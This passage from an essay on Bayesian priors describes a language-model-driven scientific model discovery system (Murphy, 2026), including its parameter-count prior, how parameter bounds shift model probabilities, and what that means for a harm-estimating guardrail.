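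The system built in *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) shows what stating a prior involves. It uses a language model to propose scientific models and numerical methods to fit them to data and calculate their probabilities. It then chooses the experiment whose result the models, weighted by probability, disagree about most. In tests on simulated chemical reactions, diabetes patients and neurons, it generally needed fewer experiments than other methods to make accurate predictions.

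Murphy gives each model m a prior probability proportional to

e^(−λC)

where C is the number of free parameters and λ sets the penalty for each one. The default is λ = 0, which makes all the proposed models equally probable. In the main runs on neurons with random behavior, λ was 2, so each parameter cost 2.9 bits. This prior counts only parameters, so it would treat sin(αx) as no more complex than αx.

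Each parameter also has its own uniform prior between a lower and an upper bound. Murphy warns that these bounds, and the way a model expresses its parameters, can substantially change the models' probabilities. For example, making the ranges of three parameters ten times wider than needed to fit the data penalizes a model by about 10 bits, more than the 7 bits that changed the guardrail's decision. If the language model chooses the bounds after seeing the data, it can make a model look better by narrowing them around the values that fit. Murphy recommends fixing the ranges beforehand, based on the mechanism and its physical units, and leaves a systematic study of the prior to future work.

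Murphy also points out that changes in the models' probabilities may have little effect on predictions if the models behave alike. In one simulated reaction, the system found the true law multiplied by three unnecessary factors, and its predictions were still accurate enough to pass the test. But a guardrail's estimate depends heavily on the models' probabilities when one theory predicts a 90% chance of harm and the other predicts 1%.
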